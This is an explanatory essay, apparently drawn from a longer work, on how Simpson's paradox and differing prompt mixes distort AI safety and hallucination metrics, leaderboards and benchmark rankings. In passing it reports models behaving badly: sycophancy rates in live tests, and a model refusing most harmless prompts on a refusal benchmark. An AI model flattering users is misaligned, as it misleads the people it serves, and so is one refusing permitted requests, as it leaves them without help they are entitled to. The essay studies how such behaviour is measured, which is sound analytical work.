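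Two models tested with simulated users can also start from the same scenario and then receive different messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports tests in which an adversarial simulated user reacts to each response. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow policy. A model that calms the user early may get easier messages afterwards, which would raise its score further. The higher score may be deserved, but the two models' scores are no longer based on responses to the same requests.

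### What counts as a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" meant to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by an unusual denominator, the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly or declined.

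Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the current version, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, which is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon is clearly more careful by either measure, but the gap between 69% and 11% is a poor guide to how many wrong answers a user would see.

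The choice of denominator can change which model scores better. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this rate was 75.0% for o4-mini and 78.2% for gpt-oss-120b, so o4-mini did better. Artificial Analysis instead divides the wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Accuracy was 23.4% for o4-mini and 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b, so the rates become 97.9% (75.0 ÷ 76.6) and 94.0% (78.2 ÷ 83.2), and gpt-oss-120b does better. It gave more wrong answers, but it also declined to answer a larger share of the questions it did not get right.

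Artificial Analysis' rate favors models that decline a lot, however little they know. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. This is reasonable for a measure of overconfidence, which is how the news site The Decoder explained the rate to readers, but less suitable for a measure of how often people get false information. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the rate also has a 5% weight in Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, and accuracy has a 10% weight.

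News reports can easily misstate the denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model answered 88% of the remaining 46% wrongly, or about 40% of all questions.

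OpenAI has also used "hallucination rate" for the share of factual claims that contain an error. That rate was 26% lower for gpt-5-main, one of the GPT-5 models, than for GPT-4o, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. The two figures differ partly because only the first includes minor errors. A claim-based rate also depends on how many claims a model makes, so a model could lower it by padding its answers with easy facts.

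### Scores that are not averages over prompts

Each of these hallucination rates divides one total by another. The score is an ordinary average when the denominator is the number of prompts, as it is for the unsafe rate. But when the denominator depends on the model's responses, two models can rank one way overall and the opposite way in every slice, even if they are given the same prompts.

In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in the scores that researchers use to train and test language models, including precision, F1 and BLEU, a measure of translation quality. They define "Simpson's bias" as the difference between a score calculated over a whole dataset and the average of the same score over single examples. Accuracy has no such bias. They were mainly concerned with training, and proved that averaging one common form of F1 over single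 examples gives almost exactly the accuracy, so a developer who trains a model on that average is in effect training it for accuracy.

The same property can produce a full reversal between two safety filters. Suppose both filters check the same 1,000 English and 1,000 Swahili prompts, with 100 harmful prompts in each language. F1 measures how well a filter catches harmful prompts without flagging harmless ones. It equals twice the number of harmful prompts caught, divided by the sum of the number of prompts flagged and the number that are harmful.

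| F1 score (higher is better) | English | Swahili | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 × 92 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.92 | 2 × 70 ÷ (300 + 100) = 0.35 | 2 × 162 ÷ (400 + 200) = 0.54 |
| Filter B | 2 × 90 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.90 | 2 × 20 ÷ (20 + 100) = 0.33 | 2 × 110 ÷ (120 + 200) = 0.69 |

Filter A has a higher F1 in each language, but B has a much higher F1 overall. A flagged 300 Swahili prompts and B flagged 20, so Swahili, where both do badly, counts for far more in A's overall score. B comes out ahead because it flagged so few Swahili prompts, even though it missed 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A plain average of the two language scores keeps A ahead, 0.635 to 0.617. An overall F1 that doesn't match any sensible average of the slice scores is a sign of this problem, and checking the number of prompts flagged in each slice will confirm it.

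### Leaderboards whose prompts change

Public leaderboards can score models on different mixes of prompts just by running for a long time. On Chatbot Arena, people type in a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength. If two models have strengths p and q, the first should beat the second with probability p ÷ (p + q). This lets the site rank models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that an AI model's strength is the same whatever people ask about.

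In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens to a ranking when the mix of prompts changes and one model leaves partway through. They invented four models, A to D, and two types of task. B beats D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% of the time on the second. Most prompts in the first 1,000 contests were of the first type, and the mix shifted toward the second type in the next 1,000. When all four models stayed to the end, the ranking reflected the whole history. When D left halfway, the ranking placed A and D too low and B and C too high.

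D's rating suffered because most of its contests with B took place when the prompts favored B. On an even mix of the two tasks, B would beat D only 55% of the time. Retirement can also make a model look better than it would have if it had stayed active, if the prompts later move toward tasks it does badly. In both cases, the model's rating depends on the mix of prompts people sent while it was active.

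The win rates in the simulation are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how wrong any real ranking was. But the conditions for the problem were present. Singh and colleagues found that the types of prompt on the Arena had shifted over time, and that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Models with downloadable weights had dropped out more often than proprietary ones (about 88% against 80%). Several of the team worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, as they disclose. The Arena measures what people prefer, not safety, but a safety leaderboard built on changing prompts would have the same weakness. Readers could detect it from the dates each model was active and the mix of prompts in each period.

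### Different requests for different models

A company that counts unsafe responses in real use may also be comparing models that serve different people and different conversations. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT used a router, a program that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and what the user asked for. Smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. In the August 2026 update, OpenAI gave free and Go users one default model and Plus and Pro subscribers another, while its coding agent, Codex, kept versions from July.

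Companies may also send risky conversations to a safer model on purpose. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 card, noted that the reasoning model did well on self-harm prompts and suggested sending it every conversation on the subject. A few months later, OpenAI mentioned "routing to specific safer models" as a possible response to problems in live use.

Routing sensitive conversations to the safer model can make it look worse. Suppose a careful model gives unsafe responses in 2% of sensitive conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while a fast model does so in 6% and 0.2%. If half of the careful model's conversations are sensitive but only 1% of the fast model's are, their overall rates will be 1.05% and about 0.26%. The careful model's overall rate is about four times as high, even though it is safer in both kinds of conversation. Similarly, a specialist hospital can have a high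 death rate because it treats sicker patients.

These invented numbers probably exaggerate the effect. OpenAI's arrangements make it likely that its models receive different mixes of requests, but they don't show how different. OpenAI reported that in early live tests, gpt-5-main was sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with users) 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. The gap between those figures could be a small hint that the two groups send different requests, but the measurements were preliminary and the gap may be noise.

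Those figures came from A/B tests, in which a company assigns users to models at random. Both models then start with the same mix of users and requests, apart from chance, so their incident rates are comparable. A/B test results don't always agree with results from deliberately hard prompts. On the mental health part of the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but in live use it seemed slightly better. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the live result, because such failures are very rare and the tests were fairly small. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live tests. Both findings could be right, since a model can get worse in the hardest conversations without much effect on the average. A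 small live test could also miss a real increase.

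## Which slices to compare within

When two models have answered different mixes of prompts, comparing them within slices often corrects a misleading aggregate. But with some slices, the aggregate is right and the comparison within slices is misleading. An evaluator can't tell which kind of slice they have from a table of counts alone. They also have to know how the counts arose, and above all whether the choice of model affects which slice a response ends up in.

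### One table, two right answers

In his 1951 paper, Simpson interpreted one table with 52 entries in two ways. In the first, a medical example, treated patients did better among both men and women but not overall. Simpson trusted the separate tables for men and women, since a treatment that helps both can hardly be worthless to people in general.

In the second story, the entries are playing cards. Half of the 12 court cards (jacks, queens and kings) in a deck are red, and so are half of the other 40. Some cards have marks, which are more common on red cards and on court cards. Among the marked cards, 4 of the 7 court cards are red, compared with 8 of the other 13. Among the unmarked cards, 2 of the 5 court cards are red, compared with 12 of the other 27. Court cards are therefore slightly less likely to be red in both groups, but only because of which cards happen to be marked. Pearl recounts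 that Simpson thought the combined table gave the "sensible answer" in this case.

Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, a report that became their 1981 article, sharpened the conflict with a table that contains a full reversal. It also has two versions, one about patients and one about plants:

| Recovered / gave a high yield | Treatment / white variety | Control / black variety |
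|---|---|---|
| Men / tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women / short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In the medical version, the doctor gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often than women with or without it. The treatment lowers the recovery rate by 10 points for each sex, so patients should avoid it, even though the combined recovery rate is higher with treatment. Someone who followed both the separate and combined rates would withhold the treatment from any patient known to be a man or a woman but give it to a patient of unknown sex, a conclusion Novick later called "ridiculous".

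The other version uses the same numbers for a farmer choosing between a white and a black variety of a plant. The white variety does worse among both tall and short plants, but 30 of the 40 white plants grew tall, compared with 10 of the 40 black ones, and tall plants yield more. Sowing white also produces the extra tall plants, so white is the better choice, which is the opposite of the right decision for the patients.

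Lindley and Novick explained the difference between the two versions through exchangeability, which is roughly the judgment that a new patient or plant can stand in for those in the data. They considered using "the language of causation" but thought the concept was not well defined. According to Pearl, Lindley came to regret avoiding it. In causal terms, the versions differ because a plant's variety affects its height, while a treatment doesn't change a patient's sex.

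### Causal diagrams and the back-door rule

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. When someone compares two options by their outcomes, a third property can fit into the diagram in several ways.

A confounder affects both the choice of option and the outcome. Sex is one in the medical example, because it influenced who got the treatment and who recovered. A mediator is affected by the option and in turn affects the outcome. In the farmer's case, height is a mediator because variety affects height, which affects yield. A collider is something that two other things affect. The marks in Simpson's deck behave like one, since they depend on a card's color and on its face. Slicing by a collider can create an association between unrelated things. If you toss two coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one tail, then whenever the first coin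 is a head, the second is a tail.

Pearl's back-door rule uses the diagram to determine which properties to slice by. You can compare two models within slices of a property if the choice of model doesn't affect the property and the slices block every back-door route between the choice and the outcome. A back-door route begins with an arrow pointing into the choice, and it can make the model and the outcome associated for reasons other than the model's own effect. Slicing by a confounder blocks a route that runs through it. A route through a collider is already blocked, and slicing by the collider, or by anything it affects, unblocks the route.

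No calculation on the counts can replace the diagram, because a mediator could produce any data that a confounder could, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The patients and plants are an example.

### The sure-thing theorem

The back-door rule is closely related to an older idea about decisions, which Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, traces to the statistician Jim Savage. In 1954, Savage described a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result.

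The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a counterexample to this. Suppose the election is for mayor, buying the property would help the Democrat win, and the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Buying the property before the election could then be a terrible decision, even if buying it afterward would be a good one whoever won.

Under Pearl's corrected version of the principle, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. The proof is the same as for two models tested on a shared mix, because the condition gives each subgroup the same weight with or without the action. Individuals may switch subgroups, as long as the proportions stay the same. The condition concerns only changes that the action causes. Most treated patients in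 Lindley and Novick's data were men, but treatment doesn't change a patient's sex, so the theorem applies.

Blyth devised a game in which the proviso fails. With Lindley and Novick's numbers, a player can bet on the recovery of a randomly drawn treated patient or a randomly drawn untreated one. The untreated patient is the better bet among both men and women, but the treated patient is the better bet overall, with a 50% chance of recovery against 40%. The choice of bet changes the sizes of the subgroups, because 75% of treated patients are men, compared with 25% of untreated patients.

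### Language and harm category

In the running example, the research group determined both the training method and the mix of languages, and language affects how often a chatbot gives unsafe responses. This creates a back-door path between method and unsafe responses: method ← group → language → unsafe response. The training method doesn't change the language of a prompt, so language is a confounder, and the comparison within each language, where B is safer, is the one to trust.

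The same reasoning applies to anything fixed before either model answers, such as harm category, prompt length, or the number of turns in a prepared conversation, if it differs between the tests and affects the unsafe rate. But slicing by language removes only the bias that comes from the mix of languages. If one group also wrote gentler prompts in both languages, or used a more lenient judge, the comparison within languages would still be biased. Pearl notes that in some causal diagrams neither the combined table nor the separate ones give the right answer, and the analyst has to measure something else.

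### Requests the model did not refuse

Slices that depend on what the model did are different. Suppose models X and Y receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts. X refuses 900, but 1% of those refusals still contain something harmful. It answers the other 100, and 60% of those answers are harmful. Y refuses 600, with something harmful in 0.5% of the refusals, and answers 400, with 50% of the answers harmful. X has the higher unsafe rate among both refusals and answers, but it gives 69 unsafe responses overall (6.9%), while Y gives 203 (20.3%).

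X is much safer, and the aggregate is right. To see why the slices mislead, suppose that X refuses everything Y refuses and 300 prompts more. The totals above are then consistent with these counts:

| Prompts | Number | Unsafe responses from X | Unsafe responses from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 600 | 3 | 3 |
| X refuses, Y answers | 300 | 6 | 140 |
| Both answer | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 69 | 203 |

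X does as well as Y on 700 of the prompts and far better on the other 300, which X refuses and Y answers. Y's answers to those 300 are unsafe less often than its answers to the 100 prompts that both models answer (47% against 60%), so they make Y's answered slice look better than X's. X's refusals of the 300 leak more often than its refusals of the prompts that both models refuse (2% against 0.5%), so X's refused slice looks worse than Y's.

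Pearl calls this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian about people who left Oklahoma for California and raised the average intelligence of both states. The same thing happens in medicine when doctors get better at detecting an illness. They reclassify some people from healthy to sick, and life expectancy appears to rise in both groups, even if treatment is no better.

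The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a real example from American schools. The average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, but it fell among students with an A+ average (619 to 607), students with a C average (434 to 424), and every group in between. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students in each group moved up to the next one. The grade groups therefore weren't comparable across years, just as "requests the model answered" isn't the same set of requests for X and Y.

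In a causal diagram, refusal is a mediator, because refusing is one of the main ways a model avoids harm. Comparing models separately on refused and answered prompts leaves out the effect of X's 300 extra refusals, which account for its entire advantage. Refusal is also a collider, because it depends on both the model and how dangerous the prompt looks. The same problem affects rates that count only an agent's completed tasks.

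The slice rates are still useful for predicting what a reviewer will find. A reviewer who reads only the answered requests should expect 60% of X's answers to be harmful and 50% of Y's. But it would be a mistake to conclude from these rates that replacing X with Y would reduce harm.

### A model that changes its own mix

After release, a model can also affect which requests it receives. Suppose a company's old model responds unsafely to 4% of risky requests and 0.2% of ordinary ones, and the new model that replaces it does so for 3% and 0.1%. The new model is better at chemistry and attracts different users, so the share of risky requests rises from 2% to 10%. The overall unsafe rate goes up from about 0.28% to 0.39%, although the new model is safer on both kinds of request.

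Here the slices and the aggregate measure different things, and both are correct. The slices estimate how the new model behaves on a given request compared with the old one. The aggregate estimates how often the service will produce unsafe responses after the release, including the model's effect on who uses the service. Multiplying that rate by the number of requests gives the total number of unsafe responses. That total covers only one company's service, and if the new users came from a less safe competitor, harm worldwide could fall.

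The aggregate has this meaning only if the new model caused the change in the mix of requests. If a news event brought in the risky requests, or the company sent them to the new model on purpose, the mix is a confounder again and the evaluator should compare within slices.

The early Covid-19 figures have the same structure. Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall, but China had the higher rate in every age group from 10 up. In *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020) compared 44,672 confirmed cases in China, reported in February 2020, with 8,026 in Italy, reported on March 9. The disease had killed 2.3% of the patients in China and 4.4% of those in Italy. About 40% of Italy's cases were in people aged 70 or over, compared with 12% of China's.

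In their diagram, country affects the age of the patients, and both country and age affect whether a patient dies. Age is a mediator, so there are several effects to calculate:

| Change from China's figures | Effect on the fatality rate |
|---|---|
| Italy's age mix and Italy's rates for each age | +2.2 points |
| Italy's rates for each age, China's age mix | −0.8 points |
| Italy's age mix, China's rates for each age | +3.3 points |

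These are the total effect, the direct effect and the indirect effect (through age). The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.5 points instead of 2.2, because Italy's advantage was largest among older patients, who made up more of its cases. The same kind of overlap between rates and mix appeared in the split of the gap between the two chatbots.

A patient who wanted to know where the disease was less deadly would need the rates for their own age group. To estimate how many confirmed patients would die, a hospital planner would need the aggregate rate. In the Italian reports up to late May, the indirect effect stayed between about 3 and 3.5 points, but the direct effect turned positive in mid-March, around when observers described the health system in northern Italy as close to collapse. That change can't be seen from the total effect, which was positive throughout. Von Kügelgen and colleagues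 found that the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs among the 12 places they studied.

The slice rates are also flawed because they count only people who tested positive. Who gets tested depends on the country's policy and on how ill people are, which often depends on their age. On the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship where health workers tested most of the people on board, about half of the detected cases had no symptoms, and the fatality rate was low. A company that calculates unsafe rates only from conversations that users reported has a similar problem, since users of one model may report more readily than users of another.

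### When two slicings disagree

The same table can show A as worse in every slice when divided one way and better in every slice when divided another. In a version of the two-chatbot example with all the counts doubled, each method answers 2,000 prompts. Half of the prompts in each language are about fraud and half are about weapons, and each method's unsafe rate within a language is the same for both topics.

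| | English | Swahili | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 54 of 1,800 (3%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 47 of 1,000 (4.7%) | 47 of 1,000 (4.7%) |
| Method B | 16 of 800 (2%) | 180 of 1,200 (15%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) |

A is worse than B in both languages but better in both harm categories. Language and harm category are both properties of the prompt that neither method affects, so slicing by either meets the first condition of the back-door rule, but only slicing by language meets the second. Harm category can't explain any of the gap between the methods, because both tests are half fraud and half weapons. Within each category, 90% of A's prompts are still in English, compared with 40% of B's, so slicing by category leaves the back-door path through language open and gives the same misleading result as the aggregate.

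A's developer could publish the two right-hand columns and truthfully say that its model is safer in every harm category. Readers should ask whether both models were tested on the same mix of languages. Slicing by both language and category would solve the problem here, since A is worse in all four combinations.

That might suggest slicing by everything available, but an extra property can also introduce bias. Suppose two methods are equally safe. Both fail on 5% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and both face 900 easy and 100 hard prompts, so each has an unsafe rate of 9.5%. Group A publishes a random half of its prompts. Group B publishes all 100 of its hard prompts and 100 easy ones, as examples of what can go wrong. Someone now compares the methods separately on published and unpublished prompts:

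| | Published prompts | Unpublished prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Method B | 27.5% | 5.0% |

Neither gap is real. Publication is a collider because it depends on both which group wrote the prompt and how hard the prompt is. Slicing by it makes B's published prompts harder than A's. The models didn't influence which prompts the groups published, so checking that a property is independent of the models before slicing by it isn't enough. Slicing by difficulty as well would make the gaps disappear again.

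Pearl describes a diagram with five such properties. Each time the analyst adds another one, the association can reverse, and the right answer alternates between the combined and the separate tables. In a hypothetical example with only two reversals, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and family income. An analyst who doesn't know the causes has no reason to choose one of these comparisons over another.

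### Is the paradox resolved?

Pearl considers Simpson's paradox resolved, though some disagree. He argues that causal diagrams explain why people find it surprising, when it can happen and which table to use.

In *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, the economist Aris Spanos (2016) attributes these reversals to bad statistical models. He gives an example with 100 working people in their thirties. A straight line fitted to all of them suggests that each extra year of schooling goes with about $470 less income, while separate lines suggest about $410 more for men and $675 more for women. Fitting a single line assumes that the errors follow the same pattern for everyone, but they are mostly positive for men and negative for women. Spanos concludes that the combined result was never trustworthy, so no genuine association reversed and there is no paradox.

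This is good advice about checking assumptions before looking for causes. Spanos also revisits a correlation of 0.95 that Yule found between England's death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. After Spanos removed the long-term trends and each year's dependence on earlier years, the correlation was 0.003, so there was almost no correlation left for a causal theory to explain.

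But the argument fails as a way of choosing between tables. Spanos rejects Lindley and Novick's combined plant table because tall and short plants have different yields, but that would leave the farmer with the two separate tables, which favor the wrong variety. Pearl replied in 2016 that he couldn't see how changing the third property from gender to blood pressure, which a drug can change, would make the same numbers well specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Spanos's standard would seem to rule out any treatment that really does work differently in different groups. The standard would also reject the comparison of 6.9% with 20.3% for models X and Y, because refusals and answers have very different unsafe rates, even though those figures come from plain counts over the same prompts.

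Other critics think reversals surprise people for reasons unrelated to causes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues imagine two bags of marbles. In each bag, a larger share of the big marbles is red than of the small ones, but when the bags are combined, the small marbles have the larger red share. People find this surprising too, even though the example raises no question about causes. In a survey of university students, only 12% recognized that the ratios in the parts don't determine the ratio in the whole. Pearl answers that people soon get used to ordinary oddities of arithmetic, but this one has fascinated experts for over a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the disagreement as one for psychologists to settle by experiment. Because the disagreement is about why reversals surprise people, an evaluator can use the back-door rule without resolving it.

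Liu and Meng argued in 2014, without mentioning causes, that analysts need only avoid comparing groups that aren't comparable. They also warned that conditioning on too little is more likely to cause serious bias than conditioning on too much. Pearl replied that deciding which groups are comparable requires causal knowledge, and that conditioning on more makes the comparison worse in Simpson's card example. The refusal example supports Pearl on both points.

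Dong, Cai and Zhao object in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding can't explain every case. For instance, a small sample can show a reversal by chance. This is a fair objection against any analysis that treats the observed rates as the true ones, and a causal diagram can't rule out a chance reversal.

The objection that matters most for safety tests comes from Memetea's 2015 doctoral thesis. Some birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. The pills' direct and total effects on clotting can therefore have opposite signs, and the diagram doesn't show which effect should guide a decision. Pearl partly accepted this, calling the paradox "resolved modulo the ability of investigators to define their research problems".

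The University of California, Berkeley, faced such a choice over its graduate admissions for 1973, when it accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This made department a mediator, so under the back-door rule, an estimate of the total effect of an applicant's sex should not slice by department. The investigators compared men and women within departments anyway, because they wanted to know whether departments were treating women unfairly. They found a small bias in women's favor.

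## Standardizing the mix

Chatbot B is safer by 1 percentage point in English and by 5 points in Swahili. Two separate comparisons are manageable, but someone ranking 20 models across 50 slices will usually want one number per model. Direct standardization provides it by averaging each model's slice rates, using the same weights for every model. Demographers use this method to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

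An evaluator first chooses slices that depend only on the prompt and capture how the test sets differ (here, by language). Then the evaluator estimates each model's unsafe rate in each slice from that model's own test. Finally, the evaluator chooses one target mix, preferably before seeing which model it favors, and uses it to weight every model's slice rates. With equal weights, A's standardized rate is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%.

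| Target mix | English / Swahili | Method A | Method B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% / 50% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 points |
| All 2,000 prompts pooled | 65% / 35% | 8.95% | 6.55% | 2.4 points |
| Mostly English | 95% / 5% | 3.85% | 2.65% | 1.2 points |

B is safer in every row, as it must be on any shared mix. Its lead in percentage points is largest with equal weights, but the ratio of A's rate to B's is largest with 95% English. A's rate is 45% higher than B's on that mix, compared with 35% higher with equal weights.

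A standardized rate is hard to interpret without its target mix. A's 11.5% is a weighted average of its slice rates, not a failure rate observed on a real set of prompts, and it isn't comparable with a rate that another evaluator standardized to 95% English. If the evaluator also publishes the slice rates, readers can apply their own target mix.

### What each target measures

Equal weights make safety in Swahili count as much as safety in English, however few people write in Swahili. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the data into slices. For example, when OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate", an equal-weight average over its categories would have given the two kinds of content about half their previous combined weight.

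Weights taken from deployment traffic suit a company that wants to know how often its users will get an unsafe response. But they correct only the proportions of the slices. If the test prompts in a slice are harder than the real requests, the standardized rate will still be too high. Replaying real traffic to both models avoids this problem. Traffic weights also give failures in rare slices little effect on the total. A's 20% unsafe rate in Swahili adds only 1 percentage point to its total when Swahili makes up 5% of requests.

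Severity weights account for some failures being worse than others. Suppose model C responds unsafely to 6% of fraud requests and 1% of weapons requests, model D does so for 4% and 2%, and 98% of requests are about fraud and 2% about weapons. D has the lower unsafe response rate when the slices are weighted by traffic (3.96% against 5.9%). In 10,000 requests, D gives 196 fewer unsafe responses about fraud but 2 more about weapons. C is the better choice if an unsafe response about weapons does more than 98 times as much harm as one about fraud. This is still direct standardization, with each slice's weight equal to its share of traffic multiplied by the harm of a failure there, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

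Evaluators can also score each model by its worst slice, which is Swahili for both, at 20% for A and 15% for B. This catches a model that serves one group of users very badly. It can't reverse a result that holds in every slice, because if B's rate is lower than A's in each slice, B's highest rate is also lower than A's highest. But the score doesn't reflect improvements in other slices, and it can penalize models tested on small slices, where chance alone can produce a high rate.

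### When the slices disagree

When the slices disagree, as in the masking example, the choice of target mix can decide which method wins. The new training method wins on 95% English traffic, with an unsafe rate of 2.8% against 4.3%. The old one wins with equal weights, and also on the worst slice, where its unsafe rate is 10% against the new method's 18%. Choosing between these comparisons means deciding how many unsafe responses in English one would accept to prevent one in Swahili, and a report that names a winner should state that decision.

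Real safety scores pose the same problem. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of program that call a model several times. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. The fourth has 500 prompts, of which the model should refuse 125 harmful ones and answer 375 harmless ones. Here are the direct results for two of the models, with the refusal column worked out from the other two:

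| Responses scored safe (higher is better) | Multiple choice | Refusal | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4% | about 57% | 73.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.4% | about 82% | 67.0% |

GPT-5.2 leads overall because the refusal prompts make up only 19% of the total. If they made up more than about 35%, Llama 4 would lead. GPT-5.2 does badly on the refusal prompts mainly because it refused 57.1% of the harmless ones. Some evaluators would call that a failure of usefulness and leave it out of a safety score, which would give GPT-5.2 a 14-point lead.

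Gringras also estimated how much each part of the design affects whether a response is scored safe. The benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation and the surrounding program 0.5%. Most of the 15.1% comes from some benchmarks being harder than others for nearly every model. This difference in difficulty doesn't change a ranking if all the models are tested on the same benchmarks, but it matters a great deal if they are tested on different ones. The interaction between model and benchmark, which can change a ranking even on shared benchmarks, explains 1.9%.

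The study's estimate of how reliably the combined score separates models is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is far too wide to show that the combined score is useless. Gringras concludes only that no one should use such a score alone to decide whether to release a model.

One way to handle disagreement about weights is to try many. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, ranks models under six sets of priorities for different kinds of user, and under 10,000 random sets of weights. The broad tiers were stable, but the order within a tier depended on the weights. This kind of check helps identify fragile results, but it doesn't remove the value judgement, because random weights are no more neutral than any others. For example, if Swahili's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the new training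 method wins only 20% of the time, but that figure is irrelevant to a service with almost no Swahili users.

Sometimes the slices measure such different things that any average is hard to interpret. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a ranking of models by their average score on existing safety tests with a ranking from newly generated attack prompts. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.016 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation rose to 0.670 when the average included only tests of whether models refuse attacks. The full average also included content-moderation tests, on which models that refused well scored badly because they produced little text for the moderation classifiers to flag. The two kinds of test cancelled out in the average, so *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting them separately.

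### How far rankings move in practice

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tests the effect of the mix directly, though on knowledge and skills rather than safety. Its database, BenchHub, labels questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other properties. The researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions from it in four ways: at random, in fixed proportions by subject, and with the subject mixes of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times and scored 15 open-weight models on the resulting sets.

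On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean depending on how the questions were drawn. Many of the gaps between models are smaller than that. Among pairs of models within 5 points of each other overall in English, the median gap was 1.24 points. Comparing one model's score on one mix of questions with another model's score on a different mix could easily put the two in the wrong order.

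The effect on rankings within a shared mix is harder to judge. In English, a model's typical rank differed by a statistically significant amount in 53.3% of comparisons between two ways of drawing the questions. But with 100 repetitions, even a small shift in rank can be statistically significant, so this percentage is a poor measure of how far models moved.

The same researchers then built test sets for five imagined products. For an English legal chatbot, the best model changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same as on the general test, but Mistral Small replaced Qwen3-30B in third place, and Qwen3-30B dropped out of the top five.

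Most rankings also appear to survive a change of mix. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the half of each benchmark's questions that were least tilted toward particular model families. Only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed. In four of the benchmarks, the extra sensitivity was concentrated among pairs whose original scores were within a point of each other. The mix therefore matters most when models' scores are close or when the new mix differs sharply from the old one, as a legal test does from a general one.

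Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, propose letting users set the weights. They studied 135,634 LMArena (then Chatbot Arena's name) votes on 53 models and sorted the prompts into 400 topics within 53 broader categories. Programming and AI accounted for about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those contests.

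Rankings in some categories had correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

Jung and colleagues built an interface in which a user picks categories, weights them and sees how the ranking changes. The user can also read sample prompts to check that a category matches its name. Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried it, and the researchers concluded that it made the rankings more transparent. The study was too small to show whether people chose better models. An interface like this makes it easy to adjust the weights until a favorite wins, so an evaluator who uses one for a published comparison should set the weights before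 seeing the ranking.

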